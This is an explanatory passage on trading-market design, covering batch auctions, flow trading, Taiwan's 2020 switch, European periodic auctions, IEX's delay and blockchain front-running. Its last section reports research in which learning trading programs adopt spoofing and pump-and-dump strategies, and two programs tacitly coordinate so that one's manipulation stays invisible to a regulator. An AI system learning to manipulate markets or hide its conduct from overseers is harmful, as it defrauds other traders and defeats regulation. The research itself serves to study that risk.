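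A faster sniper has an advantage only if the news comes so late that the sniper can still send an order but the market maker can't cancel in time:

share of news a faster firm can exploit = speed advantage ÷ length of the interval.

With a speed advantage of 0.1 milliseconds and a batch interval of 100 milliseconds, that share is 0.1 percent. In the earlier example, where the value jumped by three cents once a minute, a sniper would get a chance about once every two and a half trading days. Those chances would be worth an average of 0.003 cents a minute, so no firm would pay 0.4 cents a minute for the faster link.

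Even then, the market maker loses little if at least two snipers are fast enough to catch the late news. Each wants to buy the shares at $10.00, but the auction gives them to the highest bidder. A sniper who bids $10.01 loses to one who bids $10.02, so competition pushes the price close to $10.03. The market maker's order was to sell at $10.00 or better, so it receives about $10.03. If only one sniper is fast enough, it has no competition and still makes its profit.

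Some people have suggested ending each interval at a random time. Four University of Michigan researchers who endorsed batch auctions in a letter to the CFTC (Wah, Barr and colleagues, 2013) argued that this would bring back the race for speed. When the ending is fixed, speed matters only for news in the last moments, but a random ending could come at any time, so a faster firm always has a better chance of getting its order in before the auction closes.

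### What happens to the other strategies

Trading in frequent batches would mostly end the race to be first in line, because orders that arrive in the same interval have equal priority. Orders from earlier intervals still go first, but being a few microseconds slower rarely puts a firm in a later interval.

Auctions don't remove the reason for the queue, though. With a one-cent tick, more firms want to trade at the best price than can. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) points out that allocating shares in proportion to order size creates different incentives. Will asked for 100 shares and got 25. If he had asked for 400, he would have got 57, but he would have risked buying all 400 if a large seller had arrived. A smaller tick would make such ties rarer, as Wah and her co-authors also suggested. In continuous trading, smaller ticks encourage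 programs to outbid each other by tiny amounts, which produces a flood of messages. Sealed orders prevent this because nobody can see the price to beat.

Rebate capture could survive, because the auction rules don't cover fees. An exchange would have to decide who counts as the maker when both orders arrive in the same interval. If it paid rebates on orders left from earlier auctions, brokers would still have a reason to send customers' orders wherever the rebate was highest. Gu could also have collected rebates under that rule by placing an order in one auction and trading against it in the next.

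Order types such as Hide Not Slide would lose most of their value. Lena's and Milo's orders, sent a moment apart, would usually fall in the same interval, so Milo's would gain nothing from keeping its original arrival time. Sealed orders also can't lock another exchange's price, because the exchange that receives them doesn't display them. But an unfilled order could lock the market once the exchange published it, so exchanges would still need some form of price sliding until the SEC repeals the rule against locked markets.

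Spoofing would change form, because nobody could react to a false order entered and cancelled within one interval. But Vera could enter her order to buy 2,500 shares in one auction, and the exchange would include it in the published demand. In the next interval, she would offer her own 500 shares and cancel the false order just before the close, while other programs were bidding in response to it. The false order would have to stay in place for only one auction, though a large seller might fill it then. Coscia's trades took about two-thirds of a second, long enough for six auctions, and Sarao's orders stayed in the book for hours. Regulators would therefore still need the law against spoofing.

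### A simulated market with two exchanges

Wah and colleagues attached to their letter a simulation that Wah had built with the computer scientist Michael Wellman. In it, one stock trades on two exchanges. In each run, 250 investors arrive, about one every 13 milliseconds, and each tries to buy or sell one share. Each has a private estimate of the share's value and asks for a random amount of profit. Investors see prices on their own exchange immediately, but the national best price reaches them after a delay of up to a second.

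An infinitely fast arbitrageur sees both exchanges at once. If one investor offers a share at 105 on the first exchange and another then bids 109 on the second before the national price updates, the arbitrageur buys at 105, sells at 109 and keeps the difference of 4.

Wah and Wellman measured the total gains from trade, which are the differences between what each share was worth to its buyer and to its seller. To favour fast markets, they reduced the value of a trade by about 45 percent for each second it took. They ran each version of the market 200 times at each length of delay and found that:

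- The arbitrageur reduced the total gains even after they counted its own profit. It also widened spreads, while speeding up trades by at most 30 milliseconds.
- A single exchange with batch auctions produced larger gains than the two exchanges with an arbitrageur, for every interval from 100 to 900 milliseconds.
- Auctions also did better than the two exchanges without an arbitrageur, for intervals from 100 to 600 milliseconds.

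The third result means that much of the benefit did not come from stopping arbitrage. Suppose a seller who values a share at $10.00 and a buyer who values it at $10.03 arrive first. They trade, for a gain of three cents. Then a buyer who values a share at $10.10 arrives and has to trade with a seller who values hers at $10.08, for a gain of two cents. An auction that waited for all four would match the $10.10 buyer with the $10.00 seller, for a gain of ten cents from a single trade.

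Real continuous markets are better at this than the simulated one, which has no market makers to buy from the early seller and hold the share until the later buyer arrives. The simulation also probably exaggerates the harm from arbitrage, since its shortest delay above zero was 100 milliseconds, while the real public price stream took five or six milliseconds in 2010. *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, a follow-up by the same pair, addresses a different criticism, that the simulated investors trade too simply. In the follow-up, investors choose strategies until none would gain by switching, and the arbitrageur still reduces the gains from trade.

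### Traders who know more than the market maker

The original model of batch auctions has no traders with private information. Eibelshäuser and Smetak added such traders in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (2022) and found that market makers can then charge more than their costs, even under perfect competition.

In their example, each buy order indicates that the stock is worth one cent more. One or two buy orders will arrive before the auction closes, and both outcomes are equally likely. A seller offers two shares. Fair prices would be one cent above the current value for the first share and two cents above for the second, but she can ask 1.5 cents above for the first. If one order arrives, she sells a share for half a cent more than it is worth. If two arrive, both shares sell at two cents above the current value, which is what they are worth.

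A rival could undercut her by offering a share at 1.4 cents above. If one order arrives, he gains 0.4 cents. If two arrive, the two cheapest offers are his and her 1.5-cent one, so both shares sell at 1.5 cents above but are worth 2 cents above, and he loses half a cent. On average he loses money, so she can keep her price. In a continuous market, a seller can raise her price after the first purchase, so the price of one share doesn't depend on how many other shares will sell.

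Auctions are still cheaper for investors if public news is frequent enough compared with private information. Without public news, there is nothing to snipe and continuous trading is cheaper. Eibelshäuser and Smetak's formulas imply that the extra charge averages at most about 17 percent of the amount by which one order moves the estimated value, whatever the interval between auctions. If races account for 22 percent of trading, as they did by value in London, continuous trading is cheaper only if more than half of the remaining trades come from informed traders. The comparison is rough because the model assumes that all price jumps are the same size and every order is for one share.

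One proposed remedy is to let market makers set prices that depend on how many orders arrive. The seller could offer one share at one cent above if there is one buyer, and two shares at two cents above if there are two. Rivals could then undercut her price in one case without affecting the other, and the extra charge would disappear.

### How long should the interval be?

Traders in a batch auction wait half the interval on average. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) ranks batch auctions below both dark pools and ordinary exchanges because of this wait and because an order at the clearing price may be only partly filled. The ranking depends on conditions such as a moderate rate of arriving orders, and the disadvantage of waiting shrinks as the interval gets shorter.

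If auctions ran every tenth of a second, an order would wait a twentieth of a second on average. The London study estimated that races cost someone buying £10,000 of shares about 53 pence. If auctions removed that cost, the buyer would benefit unless a twentieth of a second was worth at least 53 pence to them. It might be worth that much to a trader reacting to news, but the auctions are meant to remove that trader's speed advantage.

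Other critics have concerns about auctions but don't recommend continuous trading. According to Eibelshäuser and Smetak's summary, Fricke and Gerig (2018) found that uncertainty about trading hurts cautious investors, and still estimated the best interval at about half a second. Du and Zhu (2017) studied traders who hold back part of their orders to avoid moving the price, and concluded that a couple of auctions a second was best. Both intervals are longer than the tenth of a second in the original proposal. Haas and co-authors (2020) warn that longer intervals allow more informed traders into each auction, which makes market making riskier.

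The interval can't be too short either, because the exchange needs time to calculate the result. In a test at the message rate of the 2010 flash crash, an ordinary laptop always finished in less than ten milliseconds.

Batch trading also produces no new prices between auctions. In Wah and Wellman's simulation, auction prices were further from the stock's value than continuous prices, because orders were older when they traded. The loss is probably small over a tenth of a second. The E-mini and SPY barely move together over ten milliseconds, so continuous prices carry little shared information at such short intervals anyway.

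### Many exchanges, many clocks

The calculation showing that batching protects market makers assumes that news arrives at random moments. If exchange A closes its auctions five milliseconds before exchange B, A's results always arrive as news just before B closes. A firm that can get from A to B in four milliseconds can trade on those results, while a market maker that takes six can't cancel its quotes in time. Bidding between fast firms would still limit the market maker's loss, but firms would again pay for speed.

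If exchanges closed their auctions at the same time, traders couldn't use one exchange's result to trade in another's auction in the same round. Light would take about 135 milliseconds to circle the Earth, so with half-second intervals even Chicago, London and Tokyo could run auctions together, and traders everywhere would know the results of the previous round. But competing exchanges would have to agree on a common clock.

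An exchange that switched to batch auctions alone would have to deal with the trade-through rule. Suppose its auction would clear at $10.03 while other exchanges are offering shares at $10.01. Under one proposed solution, the exchange would add those shares to the supply in its auction, recalculate the price and send sweep orders to buy them. Any money it saved by buying below the clearing price would go to the traders whose orders it filled. Repealing the rule would make this process optional.

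The proposal also conflicts with the exchanges' interests. Budish (2016), in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, argued that exchanges earn much of their income from co-location and fast data feeds, which made up more than 60 percent of revenue at BATS in 2011. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that the major exchanges had not adopted the auctions.

### From batches to flows

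Albert Kyle and Jeongmin Lee proposed a different change in 2017, in which traders choose how fast to buy or sell. Large investors already split their orders into small pieces to avoid moving the price, and the exchange would do this for them. *Flow Trading* (2023), which Kyle and Lee wrote with Budish, Cramton and one other colleague, combines that idea with batch auctions.

A flow order might buy 1,000 shares in total, at up to ten shares per auction when the price is $500 or less. The rate falls steadily to zero as the price rises to $501, so at $500.50 the order buys five shares per auction. If the order becomes out of date, a sniper can trade against only one auction's worth of it before its owner cancels.

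In flow trading, prices and quantities can change in tiny steps, so an order's price determines how much it trades and no rationing is needed. The five economists blame the tick for queue races, complex order types and the fee schedules that exchanges use to get around it, so they expect flow trading to reduce all three.

Traders could also place one order for several securities, such as buying one index fund and selling another whenever the gap between their prices is too large. Firms would then compete over how small a gap to accept instead of racing between two order books. This works only if both securities trade in the same auction. The E-mini and SPY trade on different exchanges under different regulators, so ending the race between them, which is the best documented, would require the most cooperation.

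LEEPS Lab's *Flow Markets*, a laboratory experiment with human traders, found that Kyle and Lee's format made markets more liquid than continuous trading did. As the 2023 paper acknowledges, the format does not protect market makers from informed traders, and large orders still move prices.

Computing the prices is harder than in a single-stock auction because the exchange has to find a price for every security at once. In simulations on an ordinary workstation, this took about 0.15 seconds for 500 securities and 100,000 orders, and 1.1 seconds for 2,000 securities. Running these auctions for the whole US stock market would therefore need either much more computing power or an interval longer than a tenth of a second.

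## What happened where batch auctions and speed bumps were tried?

The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions for years before switching every stock to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. From 2010 to 2014, it cut the time between auctions from 25 seconds to five. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the shorter intervals improved the market overall. Tseng found that they also led institutions to price their orders more aggressively and split them into more pieces. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the exchange said it had been the only major market to run such auctions all day, and it expected continuous trading to be more efficient and to let traders see prices before they traded.

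Taiwan's auctions were close to the academic design, although the exchange published unfilled orders at only the five best prices on each side. The bigger difference was the five-second interval, fifty times the tenth of a second in the original example. Taiwan's experience therefore shows how slow auctions compare with continuous trading, but is much weaker evidence about fast ones.

### Measuring a spread that nobody quotes

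Taiwan made the switch in the first weeks of the pandemic, after a sell-off had erased US$340 billion of its stock market's value in two weeks. Every stock switched on the same day, so researchers had to find a comparison group abroad. They also had to measure the spread in a market without continuous quotes.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, calculated the spread from the orders left unfilled after an auction. Suppose buyers want 20 shares at NT$10.00 and 50 at NT$9.99, while sellers offer 50 at NT$10.00. The auction trades 20 shares at NT$10.00. The lowest remaining sell price is then NT$10.00 and the highest remaining buy price is NT$9.99, so the spread is NT$0.01.

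The study matched each of the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with a similar Korean one and compared trading from November 2019 through January 2020 with trading from May through July 2020. It divided the cost of trading immediately into price impact, which is what market makers lose when prices move against them in the 15 seconds after a trade, and the remainder, which is left to cover their other costs and profit. The table shows Taiwan's averages in basis points.

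| | Auctions | Continuous trading |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.66 | 8.43 |
| Left for the market maker | 17.73 | 15.07 |
| Cost of buying and then selling (sum) | 22.4 | 23.5 |

After adjusting for the changes in Korea, they estimated that price impact rose 36.4 percent, the market maker's remainder fell 10.9 percent and the total cost rose 5.1 percent. These figures are inconsistent, because price impact rose by about 1.7 basis points and the remainder fell by about 1.9, which would make trading slightly cheaper. The mismatch is probably because the regressions rescale the data before the percentages are calculated. Price impact rose in every period they tried and in both heavily and lightly traded stocks, so market makers very probably lost more, but the evidence that investors paid more is weaker.

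Korea is also an imperfect comparison because it banned short selling a week before Taiwan's switch and kept the ban throughout the study period. Such bans usually widen spreads, so the comparison may understate any rise in Taiwan's costs.

Indriawan and colleagues attribute the market makers' extra losses to sniping, but they had no records of failed messages and couldn't see any races. Taiwan also taxes share sales at 30 basis points, or 15 for market making. For a stock at NT$298, one tick is NT$0.50, or about 17 basis points, so a profit of half a tick, typical of London's races, wouldn't cover even the lower tax. Some of the losses may therefore come from ordinary informed trading.

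### A market maker's opposite answer

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared the year before the switch with the year after, using Hong Kong as the control, and concluded that continuous trading was better on every measure. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
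|---|---|---|
| Spread | Quoted spread 13.3% wider | 0.08 to 0.2 basis points narrower |
| Shares on offer | 3.4% fewer at the best prices | More than double across the five best prices |
| Volume | 5.8% higher | 15% higher |
| Volatility | 5.4% higher | 18% lower |

The studies' results differ partly because Citadel Securities subtracted Hong Kong's 80 percent growth in volume from Taiwan's 95 percent. Relative to Hong Kong, Taiwan's volume grew only about 8 percent, which is close to the other estimate. The same correction changes the fall in volatility from 18 percent to 16 percent. The studies also measured volatility differently, one by each day's highest and lowest prices and the other by price changes over two minutes. Their results for shares on offer can both be right, because Citadel Securities found most of the increase away from the best prices.

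Citadel Securities and Indriawan and colleagues disagree about how auctions affected spreads. Citadel Securities had no direct measure of the spread under auctions, so it used two-minute volatility instead, which can fall for reasons unrelated to the spread. Indriawan and colleagues' measure is better. Either effect is small compared with the sales tax. The investor savings that Citadel Securities reports, NT$550 million to NT$1.36 billion a year, are at most 0.2 basis points of the value traded.

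A third study, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* by Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026), found that continuous trading made small and medium-sized stocks easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but barely changed the accuracy of prices for large companies. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the smaller stocks. The gains in smaller stocks are compatible with the results of Indriawan and colleagues, who studied only large companies and found higher costs mainly in the most heavily traded. The pattern also fits the theory that auctions help most where public news sets off many races, as it does in large stocks.

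None of the three studies fully isolates the effect of the matching rule, because traders could send only limit orders under the auctions, and the exchange introduced several new order types on the day it switched to continuous matching.

### Europe's auctions that borrow their prices

European exchanges offer batch auctions alongside their continuous order books. Cboe runs the best-known version, and Turquoise, a London Stock Exchange platform, has held auctions every few seconds at random times, according to *Minimalist Market Design*. Most of these periodic auctions have little in common with the academic proposal besides the name.

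| | Academic design | European periodic auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | By the clock | When an order arrives or a match looks possible |
| Price | Set by the orders in the auction | Often copied from the best prices in continuous trading |
| Role | Replaces continuous trading | Runs beside it |

When ESMA reviewed these auction systems in 2019, it found that 99.9 percent of their orders were tied to a reference price from elsewhere, and about 80 percent traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Such an auction protects a resting order from some sniping, but it depends on a continuous market for its price.

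The auctions' share of the value traded in European equities rose from 3.1 percent in 2022 to 6.2 percent in 2025, and reached 7.9 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026). Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026) gives 13 percent for April 2026, but it divides by a smaller total because its categories leave out trades made directly with banks and dealers. An advisory group whose opinion ESMA (2026) published warned that part of the shift could be temporary, because volatility affects where people trade.

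Two of the reasons for the auctions' growth have little to do with speed races. The auctions first grew quickly in 2018, when EU rules suspended much dark-pool trading. Their share rose from 0.5 percent in January to 2.4 percent in August. In October 2025, the EU replaced those limits with a simpler cap, which stopped dark pools from matching 355 securities at prices taken from other markets. Auction trading in those securities rose, mainly at Cboe, whose group also runs the largest dark pool of that kind by value. ESMA treats this as preliminary evidence that traders are moving dark orders into auctions. If they are, they have found a way around the cap, because an order matched at the midpoint within a few milliseconds is almost as hidden as one in a dark pool.

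ESMA thinks periodic auctions may also be popular partly because they allow trades at prices between ticks. In the first half of 2025, every periodic auction system made at least 40 percent of its trades at such prices, even though ESMA's published guidance said that tick rules applied to them. A buyer and a seller who trade at the midpoint each save half the spread and avoid the queue. ESMA has decided to withdraw the guidance.

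There is some evidence that the auctions also work as the theory predicts. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links them to lower losses for market makers, though the benefit was too small to offset the harm from the limits on dark pools.

In March 2021 the SEC approved periodic auctions for BYX, one of Cboe's smaller US exchanges. These auctions also run beside a continuous book, so even if they succeeded, they would cover only a small part of US trading.

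### IEX and the 350-microsecond delay

IEX, which began as a dark pool in 2013 and became an exchange in 2016, delays orders without batching them. Every incoming order passes through a coil of optical fibre, which adds a delay of 350 microseconds.

A uniform delay doesn't stop sniping by itself. If a market maker's cancellation and a sniper's order both wait 350 microseconds, they arrive in the same sequence as before. The delay helps only orders that IEX itself reprices, because IEX receives other exchanges' prices without the delay. Suppose a buyer has an order resting at the midpoint, $10.005, and prices elsewhere fall by a cent. A sniper sends an order to sell at $10.005, but IEX moves the buyer's order down to $9.995 while the sniper's order is still delayed.

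In August 2020 the SEC allowed IEX to extend this protection to displayed orders with an order type called D-Limit. IEX uses a formula to detect signs on other exchanges that the best price is about to change, such as bids disappearing one after another. When the formula predicts a fall, IEX lowers a D-Limit buy order from $10.00 to $9.99, so a sniper can no longer sell to it at $10.00. Any member, including a slow one, can use D-Limit.

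Citadel Securities sued, arguing among other things that the order type would hurt ordinary investors whose orders arrived just as a quote moved away. In July 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's approval. The judges accepted the SEC's finding that the order type was aimed at latency arbitrage and would seldom affect anyone else.

The SEC had refused a different delay in February 2020. Cboe wanted its EDGA exchange to delay orders that would trade immediately by up to four milliseconds, while letting market makers post and cancel without waiting. Four milliseconds is longer than the time a microwave link from Chicago saves over fibre, so a market maker on fibre could have cancelled its quote before a sniper on microwave could trade against it. But it could also have cancelled for other reasons, such as seeing an investor buy on other exchanges before the rest of that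 purchase reached EDGA. The SEC decided that Cboe hadn't justified delaying one group of traders and not the other.

In 2015 the Alpha exchange in Toronto began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds to protect resting orders, but exempted large post-only orders. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that fast market makers on Alpha used the delay to avoid trading with large investors whose orders were hitting several exchanges at once. Those market makers did better, but trading conditions in the market as a whole got worse.

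D-Limit leaves less room for this because the exchange's formula, rather than the order's owner, determines when an order moves. But IEX publishes the formula, so other traders can work out when IEX's quotes will move, and IEX has had to revise the formula as trading patterns changed.

### In the laboratory and on blockchains

Laboratory experiments come closer to the academic design than any of these exchanges. In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas let volunteers choose between making markets and sniping, and pay for a faster connection. Under batch auctions, the volunteers sniped less, spent less on speed and traded more cheaply than under continuous matching. Sudden shocks also did less damage. But the volunteers picked from a short menu of roles, so the experiment couldn't show what trading strategies a profit-seeking firm with programmers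 would invent.

Batching doesn't prevent front-running if the trades in a batch still run one after another, as they do on blockchains. Ethereum, a large blockchain, collects transactions into a block every 12 seconds, much like a batch auction, but a firm called a block builder chooses the order in which they run. Many trades go through automated market makers, whose prices move with each trade. An attacker can arrange to buy a token just before a customer does and sell it just after, so that the customer pays more and the attacker keeps the difference. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* calls profits from controlling the sequence an institutionalized form of the front-running that batch auctions were meant to remove.

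CoW Swap, an exchange that runs on Ethereum, groups customers' orders and gives each token one price within a group, so a customer's place in the sequence doesn't affect what she pays. Customers sign orders without sending them to the blockchain. Competing firms called solvers then propose ways to fill each group, by matching customers with each other or trading elsewhere on their behalf.

The auction removed the advantage of going first, but it gave solvers a reason to game the scoring formula. The exchange scores each solver's proposal on how much better off it leaves customers and uses the scores to pick a winner. Its rules now forbid solvers from adding trades whose only purpose is to raise the score.

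### Why exchanges have kept continuous matching

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why exchanges may not adopt batch auctions, even if auctions are better for investors and should attract business to an exchange that adopts them. Competition holds down exchanges' trading fees, so their profits come from selling speed, which auctions would make nearly worthless.

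Suppose two exchanges each earn $100 million a year from selling faster access and almost nothing from trading fees. If the first switches to batch auctions, its narrower spreads attract most of the trading, and it can charge $150 million in fees. The second loses its customers for speed, so it copies the design. Competition then drives fees back down, and neither exchange can sell speed anymore. Both end up earning less than before, so an exchange that expects to be copied quickly does better not to switch.

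A new exchange has no existing income from speed services to protect, and the trade-through rule, while it lasts, helps it attract orders. But it has to pay to build the auction and get it approved, and an established rival could copy the auction and take the profit before the new exchange recovered that cost. The NYSE copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay on a small exchange, NYSE American, in 2017, and removed it about two years later. A regulator could get auctions started by requiring them, or by protecting the first exchange to offer them from imitators for a few years, as a patent does.

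The model doesn't explain what happened in Taiwan, where the exchange had no serious rival to copy it. Indriawan and colleagues offer a simpler motive, which is that exchanges earn more when more shares trade. Volume rose after the switch, perhaps because snipers trade a lot, so an exchange can gain from a change that raises its customers' costs.

### Perhaps traders just prefer it

The other explanation is that continuous markets dominate because traders like them. A trader in a continuous market can see a firm price and take it at once, while in an auction she learns only afterwards whether her order traded. Citadel Securities argues that this uncertainty also makes it harder to keep related prices consistent. Theory gives the preference some support. Du and Zhu found that when news comes at unpredictable times, the best trading frequency is much higher than the frequency of the news, because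 traders need to be able to respond soon after it arrives.

European trading data are mixed on whether traders prefer auctions to continuous trading. Traders there can use periodic auctions whenever they like, but in 2025 these handled only 6 percent of trading, while visible continuous books handled about 45 percent, down from 54 percent in 2022. Investors don't object to auctions in general, since another 19 percent of trading happens in scheduled exchange auctions, mostly at the close, when big investors want to find many counterparties at once.

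Today's trading volume doesn't show which market design investors would choose if they could start again. Traders go where other traders already are, which favours the design that came first. Some of the volume in continuous markets also comes from sniping. The firms that earn the most from speed are also the market makers that a new exchange would need to attract.

Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, replayed real orders from a continuous market through auctions one second apart and got nearly the same trades and prices. With auctions a minute apart, price crashes became much milder. But traders would have sent different orders to an auction. Jagannathan notes that the auctions "have not caught on" despite their advantages, and calls for experiments in real markets to find out why.

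## Do learning algorithms find manipulative strategies on their own?

Sarao and Coscia knew how they wanted to mislead other traders, and each had someone write the software. A firm can also give a program an objective, such as profit, and let it find its own way to trade. If spoofing is the most profitable way, the program could learn to spoof without anyone at the firm telling it to.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that lead to the highest total. In Q-learning, a common version, the program keeps an estimate for every combination of situation and action:

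value of an action = reward now + d × value of the best action in the next situation,

where d is slightly less than 1, so later rewards count for a little less. The second term is what lets the program learn sequences. A false buy order earns nothing by itself. But if it makes the next sell order more likely to trade, part of the profit from that sale feeds back into the estimated value of the false order.

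The experiments differ in how much of the manipulation their designers supplied. Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang (2016) supplied nearly all of it by giving their program ready-made actions for spoofing and for pinging, which means sending small orders to detect large hidden ones. According to Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, the program only had to learn when these actions were profitable, given trading costs, penalties and how easy it was to trade. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang's earlier model of a spoofer selling Intel shares also took spoofing as given. Work like this shows what makes spoofing profitable, but not whether a program would discover it on its own.

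### A large order, then one on the other side

In a model first circulated in November 2023, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, gave a market maker's program only actions that are innocent on their own. At each step, the program sees how many shares the market maker holds and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can place a small or a large order at the best buy or sell price, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Resting orders expire before the next step. The reward is

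change in wealth − α × (shares held)²,

where α measures how much the market maker dislikes holding shares, or owing them.

Spoofing in this model means placing a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other. It can work because other traders react late. A large buy order makes the book buy-heavy, and other traders respond by adding buy orders. The book is therefore still buy-heavy one step later, when the large order has gone.

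Cartea and his co-authors measured how much the tilt matters by adding imaginary orders to the back of the queue in Nasdaq's records for April 2023. The table shows how often such an order for Cisco's stock would have traded within five seconds.

| State of the book | Order to buy | Order to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| Neutral | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Buy-heavy | 7.1% | 17.7% |

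Suppose the market maker holds two shares and the book is sell-heavy. If she offers a share for two steps in a row and the book stays sell-heavy, her chance of selling it is 13 percent. If the book returns to neutral for the second step, the chance is 16 percent. If she instead places a large buy order in the first step and offers the share in the second, the chance is 17.7 percent. The risk is that somebody sells to her before she sells, which leaves her holding more shares.

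Her tolerance for that risk determines what the program learns. When she holds shares, the best action changes as α rises, from a small buy order to a large buy order, then a large sell order, a small sell order and finally an immediate sale. A market maker who strongly dislikes holding shares therefore never spoofs, because she can't risk buying more. Cartea and colleagues proved that the best strategy includes spoofing for some range of α if the chances of trading meet certain conditions. The main condition is that sell orders trade more often than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and less often when it is sell-heavy. All six stocks they tested met this condition, whether the program acted every five seconds, every second or every half second.

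The range shrinks as the spread narrows, and disappears if the spread is zero, because selling immediately then costs nothing and there is no reason to take the risk.

The proof assumes that the program learns the best possible strategy. It therefore shows which strategy a successful learner would reach, but not how long learning would take or which values of α real firms use.

The model also understates the risk of spoofing. If the buy and sell queues start equal, the book becomes buy-heavy only when the buy queue is more than twice as long as the sell queue, so the false order must be about as big as the queue it joins. That was around 2,000 shares for Cisco and 120 for Microsoft. But in the model, at most one unit of that order can trade, and the order always tilts the book. When the three authors let the tilt sometimes fail, their condition still held for most of the stocks at failure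 rates of 20 to 50 percent. For Cisco and Intel, it held only up to rates of 4 to 20 percent, depending on the time between steps.

### When the false order trades

In the calculations for Amazon's stock at five-second steps, spoofing was worthwhile for the market maker only when she gained if her large order traded, although a market maker who spoofs usually hopes that it won't. She bought a share at half a spread below the midpoint, and the tilt her order had created helped her sell it quickly. For Cisco, she wanted the large order to trade if she was very tolerant of holding shares, and otherwise wanted it not to trade.

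This matters because US futures law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. In a later version of the work, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) calls the whole family "quote-based manipulation" and uses "spoofing" only for cases where the market maker would rather the large order didn't trade.

García Arenas argues that the large order's extra size serves only to mislead, because only one unit can trade and a small order would earn just as much. This holds in the model, but the one-unit limit is an assumption. In a real market the whole order can trade, so a trader who buys willingly and then sells may simply be making markets and have an honest reason to place a large order.

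García Arenas also relaxed several assumptions. The program could place orders at three price levels, two units of a false order could trade, the price could drift, or the trading day could end. In every case, manipulation was still the best strategy for some levels of tolerance.

### Two programs in one book

Cartea and colleagues also put two market-making programs into the same simulated book. One was cautious, with an α ten times as high as the other's. Each started with the strategy that would be best if it were alone. They then learned against each other until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 steps. For Cisco, the table shows the average number of spoofing sequences in 50 one-second steps.

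| Starting position | Cautious program, alone | Tolerant program, alone | Cautious program, after learning together | Tolerant program, after learning together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds shares | 33.0 | 13.9 | 20.1 | 36.5 |
| Both hold four units | 13.7 | 36.5 | 0 | 13.0 |
| One holds four units, the other owes four | 11.6 | 10.4 | 0 | 10.8 |

When both programs had shares to sell, the cautious one stopped placing false orders and sold into the buy-heavy book that the other one created. The programs exchanged no messages, and each had data only on its own holdings and the order book. A regulator looking at the cautious program's orders would see a trader selling into a buy-heavy book, which is legal.

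The authors call this learning to coordinate. In two of the three starting positions, it led to much less spoofing than the programs would have done alone. The evidence from Amazon's stock is also less consistent. With opposite starting positions and one-second steps, learning together made the two programs' large orders cancel each other out more often, in 2.3 percent of cases instead of 0.005 percent. Because both programs started with spoofing strategies already worked out, this experiment shows how they adjust to each other but can't show whether they would discover spoofing by trial and error.

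### Moving the price with real trades

A trader can also manipulate a market without false orders, by buying to push the price up and then selling at the higher price, a scheme known as pump and dump. Mizuta (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which generates many strategies, keeps the ones that earn most, and varies them to make new ones. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the algorithm arrived at a pump and dump in an artificial market. The market included trend followers, who would buy as the price rose.

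Tsaknaki and her co-authors simulated the market with a formula for how the price responds to each order, and included no other traders. Under this formula, an order 20 times as large moves the price only 35 percent further.

A trader can profit from this. Suppose every order moves the price by one cent, whatever its size. A trader buys 20 shares one at a time, paying the starting price for the first and 19 cents more for the last. On average he has paid 9.5 cents above the starting price, and the price is now 20 cents above it. He then sells all 20 shares in a single order at that price and makes 10.5 cents a share. The formula also includes a charge that grows with the size of each order, which limits how much he can profitably trade.

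The program had 21 steps in each round and had to finish without any shares. It could see only the step number, its holdings and the price. After 500 practice rounds, it bought on each of the first 20 steps and sold everything on the last one.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a trader who knows the correct formula but has to estimate its numbers from past orders, and with one who knows the exact numbers. The table shows the average profit per round in 1,000 new rounds, in units of 0.0001, at three levels of volatility.

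| Method | High volatility (0.0168) | Middle (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning program, 500 practice rounds | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Formula estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Formula estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Formula with exact numbers | 48 | 25 | 23 |

With equal amounts of data, learning by trial did much better than estimating the formula, because errors in the estimates led to costly trades. With ten times as much data and low volatility, estimating the formula did better.

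At the middle level, the exact solution earned five times as much on average as the program, but only the program's profit was statistically significant. The exact solution took larger positions, so its results varied more than six times as much, and 1,000 rounds were too few to rule out luck as the explanation for its profit.

At high volatility, no method made a reliable profit. The paper based this level on Microsoft's stock in April 2018, but it applied the volatility of a whole order, which lasts about 0.4 of a day, to each of the 21 steps. Spread across the steps, the volatility would be about 0.0037 per step, close to the middle level, where the program succeeded. The result at high volatility therefore doesn't show that the trick would fail in realistic conditions.

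It is less clear how much the program discovered. The rules forced it to close its position at the end, so it did not have to discover the dump. The reward, as printed in the paper, credits the program with the price of whatever it buys, although buying costs money. According to the paper, this sign explains why the program bought first. When the sign was reversed, the program sold for 20 steps and bought everything back at the end. Both directions are profitable in this market because the formula treats buying and selling alike. Since the sign of the reward determined the direction, the program had to discover only that it should keep trading the same way, in modest amounts.

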